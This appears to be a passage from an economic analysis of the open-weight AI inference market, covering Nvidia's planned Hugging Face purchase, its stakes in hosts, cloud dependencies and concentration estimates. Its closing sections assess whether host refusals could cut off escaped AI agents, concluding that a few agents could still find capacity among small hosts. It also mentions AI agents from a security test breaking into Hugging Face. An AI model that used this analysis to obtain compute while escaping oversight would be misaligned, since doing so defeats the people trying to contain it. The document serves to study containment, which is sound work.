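| Personal computers | Small models fit; Nvidia versions lead llama.cpp's downloads | From almost nothing to 0.5 trillion written tokens a day, for 100,000 to ten million users | The number of users, their models and how much they run them |

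## Shared owners and suppliers behind the hosts

Counting hosts can overstate how many separate companies would have to agree for a refusal to take effect. Two hosts may have the same owner, rent machines from the same cloud, or depend on the same manufacturer for chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is a host on OpenRouter, owns shares in several other hosts, and sells them their processors. In September 2026 it also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models.

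### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia announced a price of $12,930,300,000 for Hugging Face. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion and employees up to $1 billion for staying, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the securities filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reports that the companies still needed regulators' approval and expected to finish in the first half of 2027.

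*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) notes that, as of 29 October, the department had announced neither a challenge nor a second request, the formal demand for documents that prolongs a merger review.

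Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion, which would have bought about 7 percent of the company. In the summer of 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia himself. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, attributes the change of mind to a break-in that July by AI agents from an OpenAI security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with closed models, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory.

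If the sale closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, the site from which most new hosts would get their weights. Deleting a model there could slow the replacement of hosts that refused to serve it. Nvidia would also own Hugging Face's tools for deploying models and employ the core developers of llama.cpp, the program behind much local use. Fortune suggests that Nvidia could also use Hugging Face as an outlet for cloud capacity it has guaranteed but customers leave idle.

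Nvidia has promised to let users choose their clouds, hosts and chips, and to keep the site open to open models from every maker. Nvidia itself has released more than 500 of the over 3 million models there. The promise addresses favouritism, but not what Nvidia would do if a government told it to take a model down. The securities filing lists government restrictions on open models as a risk to the platform.

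### Nvidia's shares in the hosts

Nvidia owns shares in five hosts that appear in OpenRouter's traffic. Fireworks AI names it among the investors in its July 2026 funding round, and Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026) also names it as an investor. Baseten lists it among its investors to date, and SiliconANGLE's *AI inference startup Baseten hits $5B valuation in $300M round* (2026) gives the reported amount. The trade site AI Tech Connect reports Nvidia's stake in DeepInfra, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) reports its stake in CoreWeave, which both rents out machines and sells inference.

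| Host | Nvidia's investment | Size of the stake bought |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | A further $2 billion at $87.20 a share, January 2026 | About 22.9 million shares |
| Baseten | Reportedly $150 million, January 2026 | About 3% |
| DeepInfra | Part of a $107 million round, May 2026 | Unknown |
| Together AI | Part of an $800 million round, July 2026 | Under 10% |
| Fireworks | Part of a $1.505 billion round, July 2026 | Under 9% |

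Investors in Fireworks' round together bought at most 8.6 percent of the company ($1.505 billion raised divided by a $17.5 billion valuation), and Nvidia was one of at least nine. The same calculation gives a limit of 9.6 percent for Together AI, which Sacra says was valued at $8.3 billion. Nvidia may hold more from earlier rounds, but its stakes still look small.

Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten and DeepInfra have dozens of named investors between them, but only Nvidia is named as an investor in more than one of the four. Some investors in a single host have other interests in the market. For example, CapitalG, Google's growth fund, co-led Baseten's January round, and Google itself rents out machines and competes with Baseten as a host.

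Treating Nvidia and the five hosts as one company in the August estimate of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter gives an upper limit on how much these ties could affect concentration.

| | Share of open-weight tokens, 26 August (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's own service | 9.4 |
| DeepInfra | 5.1 |
| CoreWeave | 2.2 |
| Together AI | 1.6 |
| Fireworks | 0.5 |
| Baseten | 0.1 |
| Together | 18.8 |

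The combined company would be the largest host on the router, ahead of Xiaomi. Squaring the six hosts' combined share instead of squaring each share separately adds 18.8² − 121, or about 232 points, so the HHI rises from 677 to 909 and the effective number of hosts falls from 15 to 11. The market would still be unconcentrated under the 2023 merger guidelines. This calculation treats the six hosts as one company, but a holding of a few percent does not give an owner that much control.

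The adjustment is similar for a single model. Nvidia owns shares in at least four of the 29 hosts that OpenRouter listed for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in November. Counting those four as one host leaves 26.

Nvidia's reach is probably wider among direct customers. The list includes Fireworks, Together AI and DeepInfra, the specialised hosts whose own token totals are public. It also includes Baseten, which reports more than a billion requests a day but no token count.

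### Whose machines the hosts rent

Many hosts own few or none of the machines they use, and their suppliers are hard to identify from outside. Privacy rules help a little, because companies that handle personal data often publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that may process the data for them. A host's list usually includes its cloud providers.

Replicate's *Subprocessors* lists Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and CoreWeave as hosting the company's infrastructure. All three also sell inference, so Replicate rents from its competitors. Modal, another host, uses Oracle's cloud, according to an Oracle press release (2024). The release does not state whether Oracle was Modal's only supplier, and the arrangement may have changed in the two years since.

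Baseten has spread its machines much further, reporting in June 2026 that it ran 87 clusters on 18 clouds. Baseten (2026) added another supplier, Buzz HPC, in a notice of 6 November. If the clusters were of equal size and evenly spread, losing one cloud would remove less than 6 percent of Baseten's capacity. The real distribution is not public, and a few large clouds could easily hold most of the capacity.

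DeepInfra, by contrast, owns its processors, AI Tech Connect reports, and keeps them in eight American data centres, so no cloud provider could switch them off. However, all eight sites are under the same government.

Some of Together AI's suppliers are also its investors. In July it announced commitments for more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity that new investors will finance separately. Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of the Saudi oil company, led that month's funding round. In August Together AI agreed to a partnership with Humain, a Saudi AI company, for 250 megawatts of power and 120,000 chips, according to Sacra. Together AI is an American host, but part of its supply may come to depend on decisions in Riyadh as well as Washington, and most of its customers would have no reason to know this.

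### Ten hosts on three clouds

The count depends on whether it covers hosts or the clouds they rent from. Suppose ten hosts each carry 10 percent of a model's traffic and own no machines. Five rent everything from cloud A, three from cloud B and two from cloud C.

| Level | Companies | Shares of traffic (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 10 | ten of 10 each | 1,000 | 10 |
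| Clouds | 3 | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | 2.6 |

To stop all the traffic, either ten hosts or three clouds would have to refuse it. Cloud A alone can stop half of it, which would otherwise take five hosts acting together.

Suppose the five hosts on cloud A move half of their machines to cloud B. If A then refuses service, total capacity falls by 25 percent instead of 50, and all ten hosts stay open, though five are short of machines. If one of the ten buys its own machines, three clouds are no longer enough to shut down every host. Baseten and DeepInfra have taken these two routes, so simply counting clouds overstates their risk.

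A host can close one customer's account without affecting the others, but a cloud in this example can cut off that customer only by getting the hosts to do it or by shutting down the hosts' machines, which would cut off everyone else too. To keep one escaped AI agent away from the model, the organisers would therefore still need all ten hosts to cooperate, unless they were prepared to stop the service for the whole market.

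### Mergers, exits and new hosts

Some recent deals tie a host to another company without changing the host's name. In December 2025 Nvidia reached a $20 billion agreement with Groq, which makes chips and runs open models on them. Nvidia licensed the technology and hired Groq's top executives instead of buying the company, and Stan reports that the Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia chose that form to avoid a merger review. Groq was still serving traffic through OpenRouter eight months later, so a count of listings would show no change. Adding Groq's 0.3 percent to Nvidia's share would raise the August HHI by less than six points, so the deal hardly matters for volume. The loss of an alternative matters more, because Groq was one of the few hosts with chips of its own design.

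Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes a similar arrangement, worth $6 billion, between Nvidia and Poolside in August 2026. Poolside makes open-weight models and serves them on OpenRouter. Nvidia also backs Reflection AI, which also makes open-weight models, and Stan reports talks about a takeover or a larger investment.

ABI Research's *AI Inference Providers* (2026) treats consolidation among hosts that serve other makers' models as one of the market's main developments. According to the title of a related ABI publication from the second quarter, the cloud company Nebius is strengthening its inference service with Eigen AI and Clarifai, but the title does not establish whether either company still sets its own terms for customers. Baseten has bought Parsed, but Parsed specialised in training models, so the purchase did not reduce the number of hosts.

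Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter was expected to close within weeks of the August announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price, and press reports ranged from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Hugging Face now sends its language-model requests through OpenRouter, so a request could soon start on a site that Nvidia owns, pass through a router that Stripe owns, and end at a host in which Nvidia has shares.

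Failures are harder to track than mergers because a small host can stop answering requests without announcing anything, as AtlasCloud may have done in November. OpenRouter removed three other hosts that month after the data leaks.

The lists of hosts kept growing through 2025 and 2026 as newcomers outnumbered the hosts that were lost, and some new hosts, such as TypeSafe, soon ranked among the larger ones on OpenRouter. But a new host adds less variety than it seems to if it rents from a cloud that already supplies ten others. It may help a customer whom the existing hosts have refused, but it could still go down with the others if that cloud fails.

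### What owners and suppliers could refuse

Host shares probably understate concentration where one owner's or supplier's decision affects several hosts. Chips are the clearest case. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* lists Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks and Together AI as running on its Blackwell processors. These four hosts compete for the same customers but share at least one supplier, and using several clouds does not change that if the clouds buy the same chips.

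There is some reason to think Nvidia could use this position. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. 鲍 adds that an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. If the suspicion is correct, a host that needs next year's chips might find it hard to ignore Nvidia's requests on other matters, such as which models to carry. A government with power over Nvidia but not over the host could apply the same pressure through Nvidia.

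But that pressure works slowly, because a host can keep running the processors it already has if a chip maker refuses to sell it more. The chip maker also has a strong commercial reason to want more companies running more inference. The department's questions are reportedly about sales and competition, not about cutting off users.

A minority stake gives Nvidia even less control over individual requests. An investor with 3 percent of Baseten can vote its shares and may learn more about the business than outsiders, but it does not run the system that accepts or closes accounts. If Nvidia owned all of Hugging Face, however, it could set the site's rules directly.

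Cloud providers can credibly threaten to end a host's contract, but they may know little about what the host is doing. Oracle says in its release that Modal uses "bare metal" machines, meaning that Modal gets whole physical computers and runs its own software on them. The cloud provider can measure the hours and electricity used, but it would not ordinarily read the prompts or know which of Modal's customers sent them. It would have to ask Modal to identify the customer and close the account.

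## The share held by the largest platforms and what cutting them would remove

Estimates of concentration among the companies that run open-weight models range from an HHI of about 240 to one above 4,500. They differ mostly because they cover different users' traffic. The market looks unconcentrated on OpenRouter, whose customers chose a service that spreads their requests across hosts. It looks highly concentrated on Vercel's gateway, among Chinese clouds, and in the volumes that Fireworks and Together AI report.

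The lowest concentration figure is for self-run copies. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) surveyed servers that run Ollama, a program for local models, and are visible from the public internet. It found them on 4,465 autonomous systems, which are networks each under one operator. One of Alibaba's networks had 8.0 percent of the servers, followed by the hosting company Hetzner with 6.1 percent, Tencent with 4.2 and Contabo with 4.0. Overall, the servers were as dispersed as if they were split equally among 41 networks. The five largest networks all belong to cloud or hosting companies, so many of these copies probably run on rented machines. By country or region, the HHI was 1,500, equivalent to an equal split among about seven countries.

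| Window | Date | Tokens per day | Largest share | CR4 | HHI | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September version) on OpenRouter | 1 December 2026 | about 1.9 trillion | 15% | at least 49% | at least 850 | One recent model with many hosts |
| Hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash (April version) on OpenRouter | 18 November 2026 | unknown | 45% | 77% | about 2,500 | One ageing model |
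| OpenRouter, open-weight hosts | 26 August 2026 | 10.4 trillion | 15% | 43% | 677 | Customers who wanted a choice of hosts |
| OpenRouter, all hosts | 27 November 2026 | about 37 trillion | 17% | 42% | 596–650 | Includes closed models |
| Vercel AI Gateway, open-weight traffic | June 2026 | about 0.2–1.1 trillion | 67–78% | at least 86% | at least 4,500 | May credit hosts' tokens to model makers |
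| Chinese public clouds | First half of 2025 | 3.0 trillion | 49% | at least 93% | 3,419–3,468 | Includes closed models |
| Fireworks, Together AI and OpenRouter's open-weight hosts, combined | August 2026 | 63.5 trillion | 63% | 88% | about 4,400 | Omits most other direct traffic |
| Visible Ollama servers, by network | 2026 | not counted | 8% | 22% | 243 | Counts servers, not tokens |

The two rows for OpenRouter as a whole give similar figures, but the largest hosts had changed. Only four of the ten largest open-weight hosts in August were among Vantage's fifteen largest hosts of any kind in late November. Xiaomi, the largest in August, was not among the fifteen.

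The combined row overstates concentration because it includes everything Fireworks and Together AI report, but only the traffic OpenRouter sent to other hosts. It omits, for example, DeepSeek's sales to its own customers. Concentration could still plausibly be high among direct customers, who often sign with one company and stay with it.

Counts of models and makers can't fill these gaps. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that five model families had 87.4 percent of the observed demand for hosted open-weight models, and the largest had 32 percent. The trend in concentration also depends on the unit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's internal records to calculate the HHI among makers of all models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, it fell from 1,509 to 1,117 by tokens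 but rose from 1,996 to 3,436 by spending. Nobody has published a comparable series for hosts.

### A combined estimate for late August 2026

The published volumes can be added up once the overlap is removed. OpenRouter's open-weight hosts carried 10.42 trillion tokens on 26 August, of which Fireworks handled 0.05 trillion and Together AI 0.16 trillion. Those tokens are presumably already in the two companies' own totals, so the rest is

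10.42 − 0.05 − 0.16 = 10.21 trillion.

Adding the 40 trillion that Fireworks AI reported and Together AI's 13.3 trillion gives

40 + 13.3 + 10.2 = 63.5 trillion,

and Fireworks and Together AI have 53.3 / 63.5, or 84 percent of it.

Small errors in the inputs barely change the two companies' share. *Fireworks the inference layer for the open model era* (Dholakia, Feinstein and Bondy) puts Fireworks at about 43 trillion tokens a day, which would raise that share to 85 percent. If Fireworks' true volume were only 20 trillion, the share would still be 77 percent. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) adds support for Vantage's count of 18.4 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, which had looked high next to the router's own round numbers. The article puts OpenRouter at 137 trillion a week in early September, or 19.6 trillion a day.

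The much larger uncertainty is the volume of unpublished traffic, which comes from open-weight models on the big clouds, direct sales by other hosts, and self-run copies. If that traffic were 50 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks and Together AI would have 47 percent of the total, and if it were 200 trillion, they would have 20 percent. Both traffic figures are assumptions, but the evidence can at least put bounds on them.

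Partial counts exist for some of the missing traffic. Chinese public clouds averaged 15.8 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026, and open-weight models could have accounted for between 11 and 90 percent of those clouds' language-model revenue. If their share of tokens was in the same range, they handled 1.7 to 14.2 trillion tokens a day. Vercel's gateway adds roughly 0.4 to 1.8 trillion, although some of this may have gone to Fireworks or Together AI. The customised model that Inworld runs for Janitor adds 0.6 trillion. The total is between 3 and 17 trillion tokens a day, excluding Amazon, Microsoft, Baseten and self-hosted models.

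A ceiling can come from worldwide use. Borri and colleagues estimate it at 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or 167 to 233 trillion a day, for open and closed models together. Google alone reported 107 trillion a day, presumably almost all from its closed models. Fireworks, Together AI and OpenRouter carried about 43 trillion. At the top of the range, this leaves

233 − 107 − 43 = 83 trillion tokens a day

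for everyone else, including everything OpenAI and Anthropic sold directly. Fireworks and Together AI each grew by about a third between May and August, and the same growth would bring the remainder to about 110 trillion.

The worldwide estimate must omit most Chinese use, because China's national total exceeded 500 trillion tokens a day in June. Adding up to 14 trillion for the Chinese public clouds brings the ceiling to about 125 trillion. The unseen traffic could reach 200 trillion only if it included what Chinese companies process in their own apps. Those apps and other Chinese uses, excluding the closed Doubao model, account for more than 300 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter of that would be enough to reach 200 trillion.

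| Unseen open-weight tokens per day | Basis | Total | Fireworks and Together AI | Fireworks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Published volumes only | 63.5 trillion | 84% | 63% |
| 3 trillion | Low end of partial counts | 66.5 trillion | 80% | 60% |
| 17 trillion | High end of partial counts | 80.5 trillion | 66% | 50% |
| 50 trillion | Assumption | 113.5 trillion | 47% | 35% |
| 125 trillion | Ceiling without Chinese companies' own apps | 188.5 trillion | 28% | 21% |
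| 200 trillion | Assumption | 263.5 trillion | 20% | 15% |

The 125 trillion estimate is almost certainly too high, because it includes all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's direct sales as if they were open-weight. Fifty trillion is a reasonable middle value, but the two companies' share could still be from about 30 to 80 percent.

Two other figures are of limited help. Vickery and Sarracino put OpenRouter at 5 to 10 percent of the world's tokens. Their other numbers imply that it carried about 2.8 trillion a day, which would make the world total 28 to 56 trillion a day, well below what Google alone reported. They also report that the makers of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, each claim about 400,000 processors in production. Those 800,000 processors would each have to handle about 720 tokens a second to process 50 trillion a day, or about 2,900 a second to process 200 trillion. Either rate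 is believable because most agent traffic is cached text, so the number of processors doesn't narrow the range.

### Standard models and customised ones

All these shares include models that belong to a single customer. Fireworks says customised models accounted for 95 percent of its daily tokens, which would mean only about 2 trillion a day came from standard ones.

The two companies' share of standard-model traffic then depends on Together AI, whose split between standard and customised models is unknown. If all its traffic came from standard models, the two companies had 15.3 of 25.5 trillion published tokens, or 60 percent. If only 5 percent did, they had 2.7 of 12.9 trillion, or 21 percent. The lower figure may be closer, because customised models also account for 95 percent of Baseten's tokens, according to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building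 the Inference Cloud*, a second-hand summary of an interview.

If Fireworks refused service, a new customer who wants a standard model would therefore lose much less of the supply open to them than one would expect from Fireworks' total volume.

### What a refusal would remove

Only OpenRouter's data give a share for every host, so its August figures are the best available basis for calculating the effect of hosts refusing customers. If the largest hosts refused every customer at once, the initial loss would equal their combined share.

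Some of the traffic would then move. Let s be the share cut, and k the spare capacity of the remaining hosts as a fraction of the traffic they already carry. The share that stays removed is

s − k × (1 − s),

or zero if the result is negative. If the four largest hosts, with 43 percent of the traffic, refused and the others could take on 20 percent more, it would be 0.43 − 0.2 × 0.57, or about 32 percent. The table uses two assumed capacities, 20 and 100 percent, because no public figure shows how many machines the hosts have idle.

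| Hosts that refuse | Removed at first (tokens per day) | Share removed at first | Stays removed if k = 20% (assumed) | Stays removed if k = 100% (assumed) | Spare capacity needed to replace everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 1.6 trillion | 15% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Largest four | 4.5 trillion | 43% | 32% | 0% | 76% |
| Largest ten | 7.5 trillion | 72% | 66% | 43% | 253% |

Losing one host would have little effect after the initial disruption, even if the remaining hosts had little spare capacity. If ten were lost, there would be a shortage even if every remaining host could double its traffic. Spare capacity would matter most if four hosts were lost, because the lasting loss could range from nothing to a third of all traffic.

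The same formula gives a similar answer for the combined estimate. With 50 trillion unseen tokens, a refusal by Fireworks and Together AI would remove 47 percent at first. If the remaining hosts had 20 percent spare capacity, 36 percent would stay removed, and if they had 100 percent, none would. The 100 percent case is too optimistic, because some of the unseen capacity belongs to companies that run models for themselves and don't sell inference, and because customised models would take time to move.

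Past growth is only a rough guide to k. DeepInfra and DeepSeek grew fast on OpenRouter, but most of that growth may have been cached text. Tencent's apparent fall is probably a counting error, so it likely wasn't a real test of the other hosts.

OpenRouter's overall growth is a steadier guide. Its weekly volume rose by 53 percent between early September and the week to 22 November. If the remaining hosts grew at that pace and demand stayed flat, they would need about fifteen weeks to replace the four largest hosts and seven or eight months to replace the ten largest. This growth figure also mixes cached and new text, and it includes closed models. Buying more machines could also take longer during a shortage, because all the remaining hosts would be trying to buy them at once.

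A shortage would push up prices, but how customers would respond is less certain than it first seemed. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host loses about 1.1 percent of its tokens when its price rises by 1 percent. Borri and colleagues repeated the comparison between hosts of the same model using OpenRouter's own records and found no reliable effect (coefficient 0.28, t-statistic 0.79). This is surprising because OpenRouter's default draw favors cheaper hosts, but many large customers may override it or pay prices that differ from the listed ones. Neither study estimated how total demand would change if every host became more expensive, so they don't show which customers would stop buying first.

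### One buyer's options

The shares above measure how tokens are divided among platforms. A single buyer loses access to a model only if every host that offers it on acceptable terms refuses them, and the number of such hosts can stay high even when a few platforms carry most of the traffic.

If the four largest hosts of the September version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had refused to serve it on 1 December, about half of its traffic would have stopped and 21 of its 25 hosts would have remained. For the April version of V4 Flash, refusals by the four largest hosts would have stopped 77 percent of the traffic and left nine of 13 hosts. Some of the remaining hosts carried almost no traffic.

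The number of hosts matters even if nearly all of them would cooperate in refusing a buyer. Suppose each host would refuse a particular buyer with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all n hosts refuse is 0.9ⁿ, which is 66 percent for four hosts and 11 percent for 21. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because hosts may answer to the same government, rent from the same cloud or follow the same list of banned customers. Each of these would raise the chance that they all refuse.

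Legal conditions, speed and quality limit which hosts are acceptable, and many buyers use fewer alternatives than they could. The average OpenRouter account in Borri and colleagues' data used more than five models, but in April 2026 only 36 percent of applications used at least two, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. On Vercel's gateway, the number of models rises steeply with request volume. Constellation Research reports an average of one model for teams with 100 to 1,000 requests a month and 35 for those with more than 10 million. The heaviest users may therefore have the most experience switching, though their volumes are the hardest to move elsewhere. These figures are counts of models, and a customer can get several models from one host.

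### Whether concentration amounts to a point of control

A company that needs hundreds of billions of tokens a day can't buy them from a host that serves five billion. EconoTimes reports that seven small hosts with ties to cryptocurrency together processed 226 billion tokens a day in October, 7.5 times their January level. Their October total is 3 percent of what the ten largest open-weight hosts carried on OpenRouter in August, and less than half of Janitor's workload at Inworld alone.

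Large hosts may also be short of machines. Baseten's chief executive said of computing capacity, "That's what keeps me up at night," according to Podcast Digest. If the big hosts have little to spare, the small ones probably can't rent thousands of processors at short notice either. Vickery and Sarracino write that a customised model may also perform worse on a rival's software, because its weights suit the memory layout of the system that produced it. People in the industry told them that the best hosts' own software beats the free alternatives by about 10 percent on unmodified models and by considerably more on customised ones. Vickery and Sarracino work for an investment firm with a thesis to defend about these companies, but their point about customised models agrees with what Fireworks' own figures imply.

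The August table can give a rough idea of how widely this argument applies. If a host could take on a new customer equal to at most 20 percent of its existing traffic, which is also an assumption, a buyer of one billion tokens a day would need a host that already carries at least five billion.

| Buyer's tokens per day | Hosts large enough, 26 August | After the four largest refuse | After the ten largest refuse |
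|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| 10 billion | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| 100 billion | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts include hosts that serve only their own models, so fewer would offer any one model. They also leave out direct traffic. By their reported totals, Fireworks and Together AI could each take on a customer using a trillion tokens a day under the same rule. Either way, large buyers depend on a handful of companies. If ten refused to serve a buyer of 100 billion tokens a day, there could be no single host left on OpenRouter big enough to do so.

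The argument fails for small buyers. A billion tokens a day would cover about 2,400 coding sessions like the earlier example, which used 420,000 tokens over 20 turns. Even after ten refusals, 44 hosts were large enough to supply that much. A few escaped AI agents would be small buyers by this measure, while a population running hundreds of thousands of sessions a day would approach the 100-billion row. Refusals by the largest hosts might therefore limit how far such a population could grow, but they would not deny inference to a few agents.

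Controlling the large buyers also depends on an up-to-date list of hosts. The ten companies that carried 72 percent of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic in August carried between 44 and 63 percent of it in November, if Vantage's figures for that month are right.
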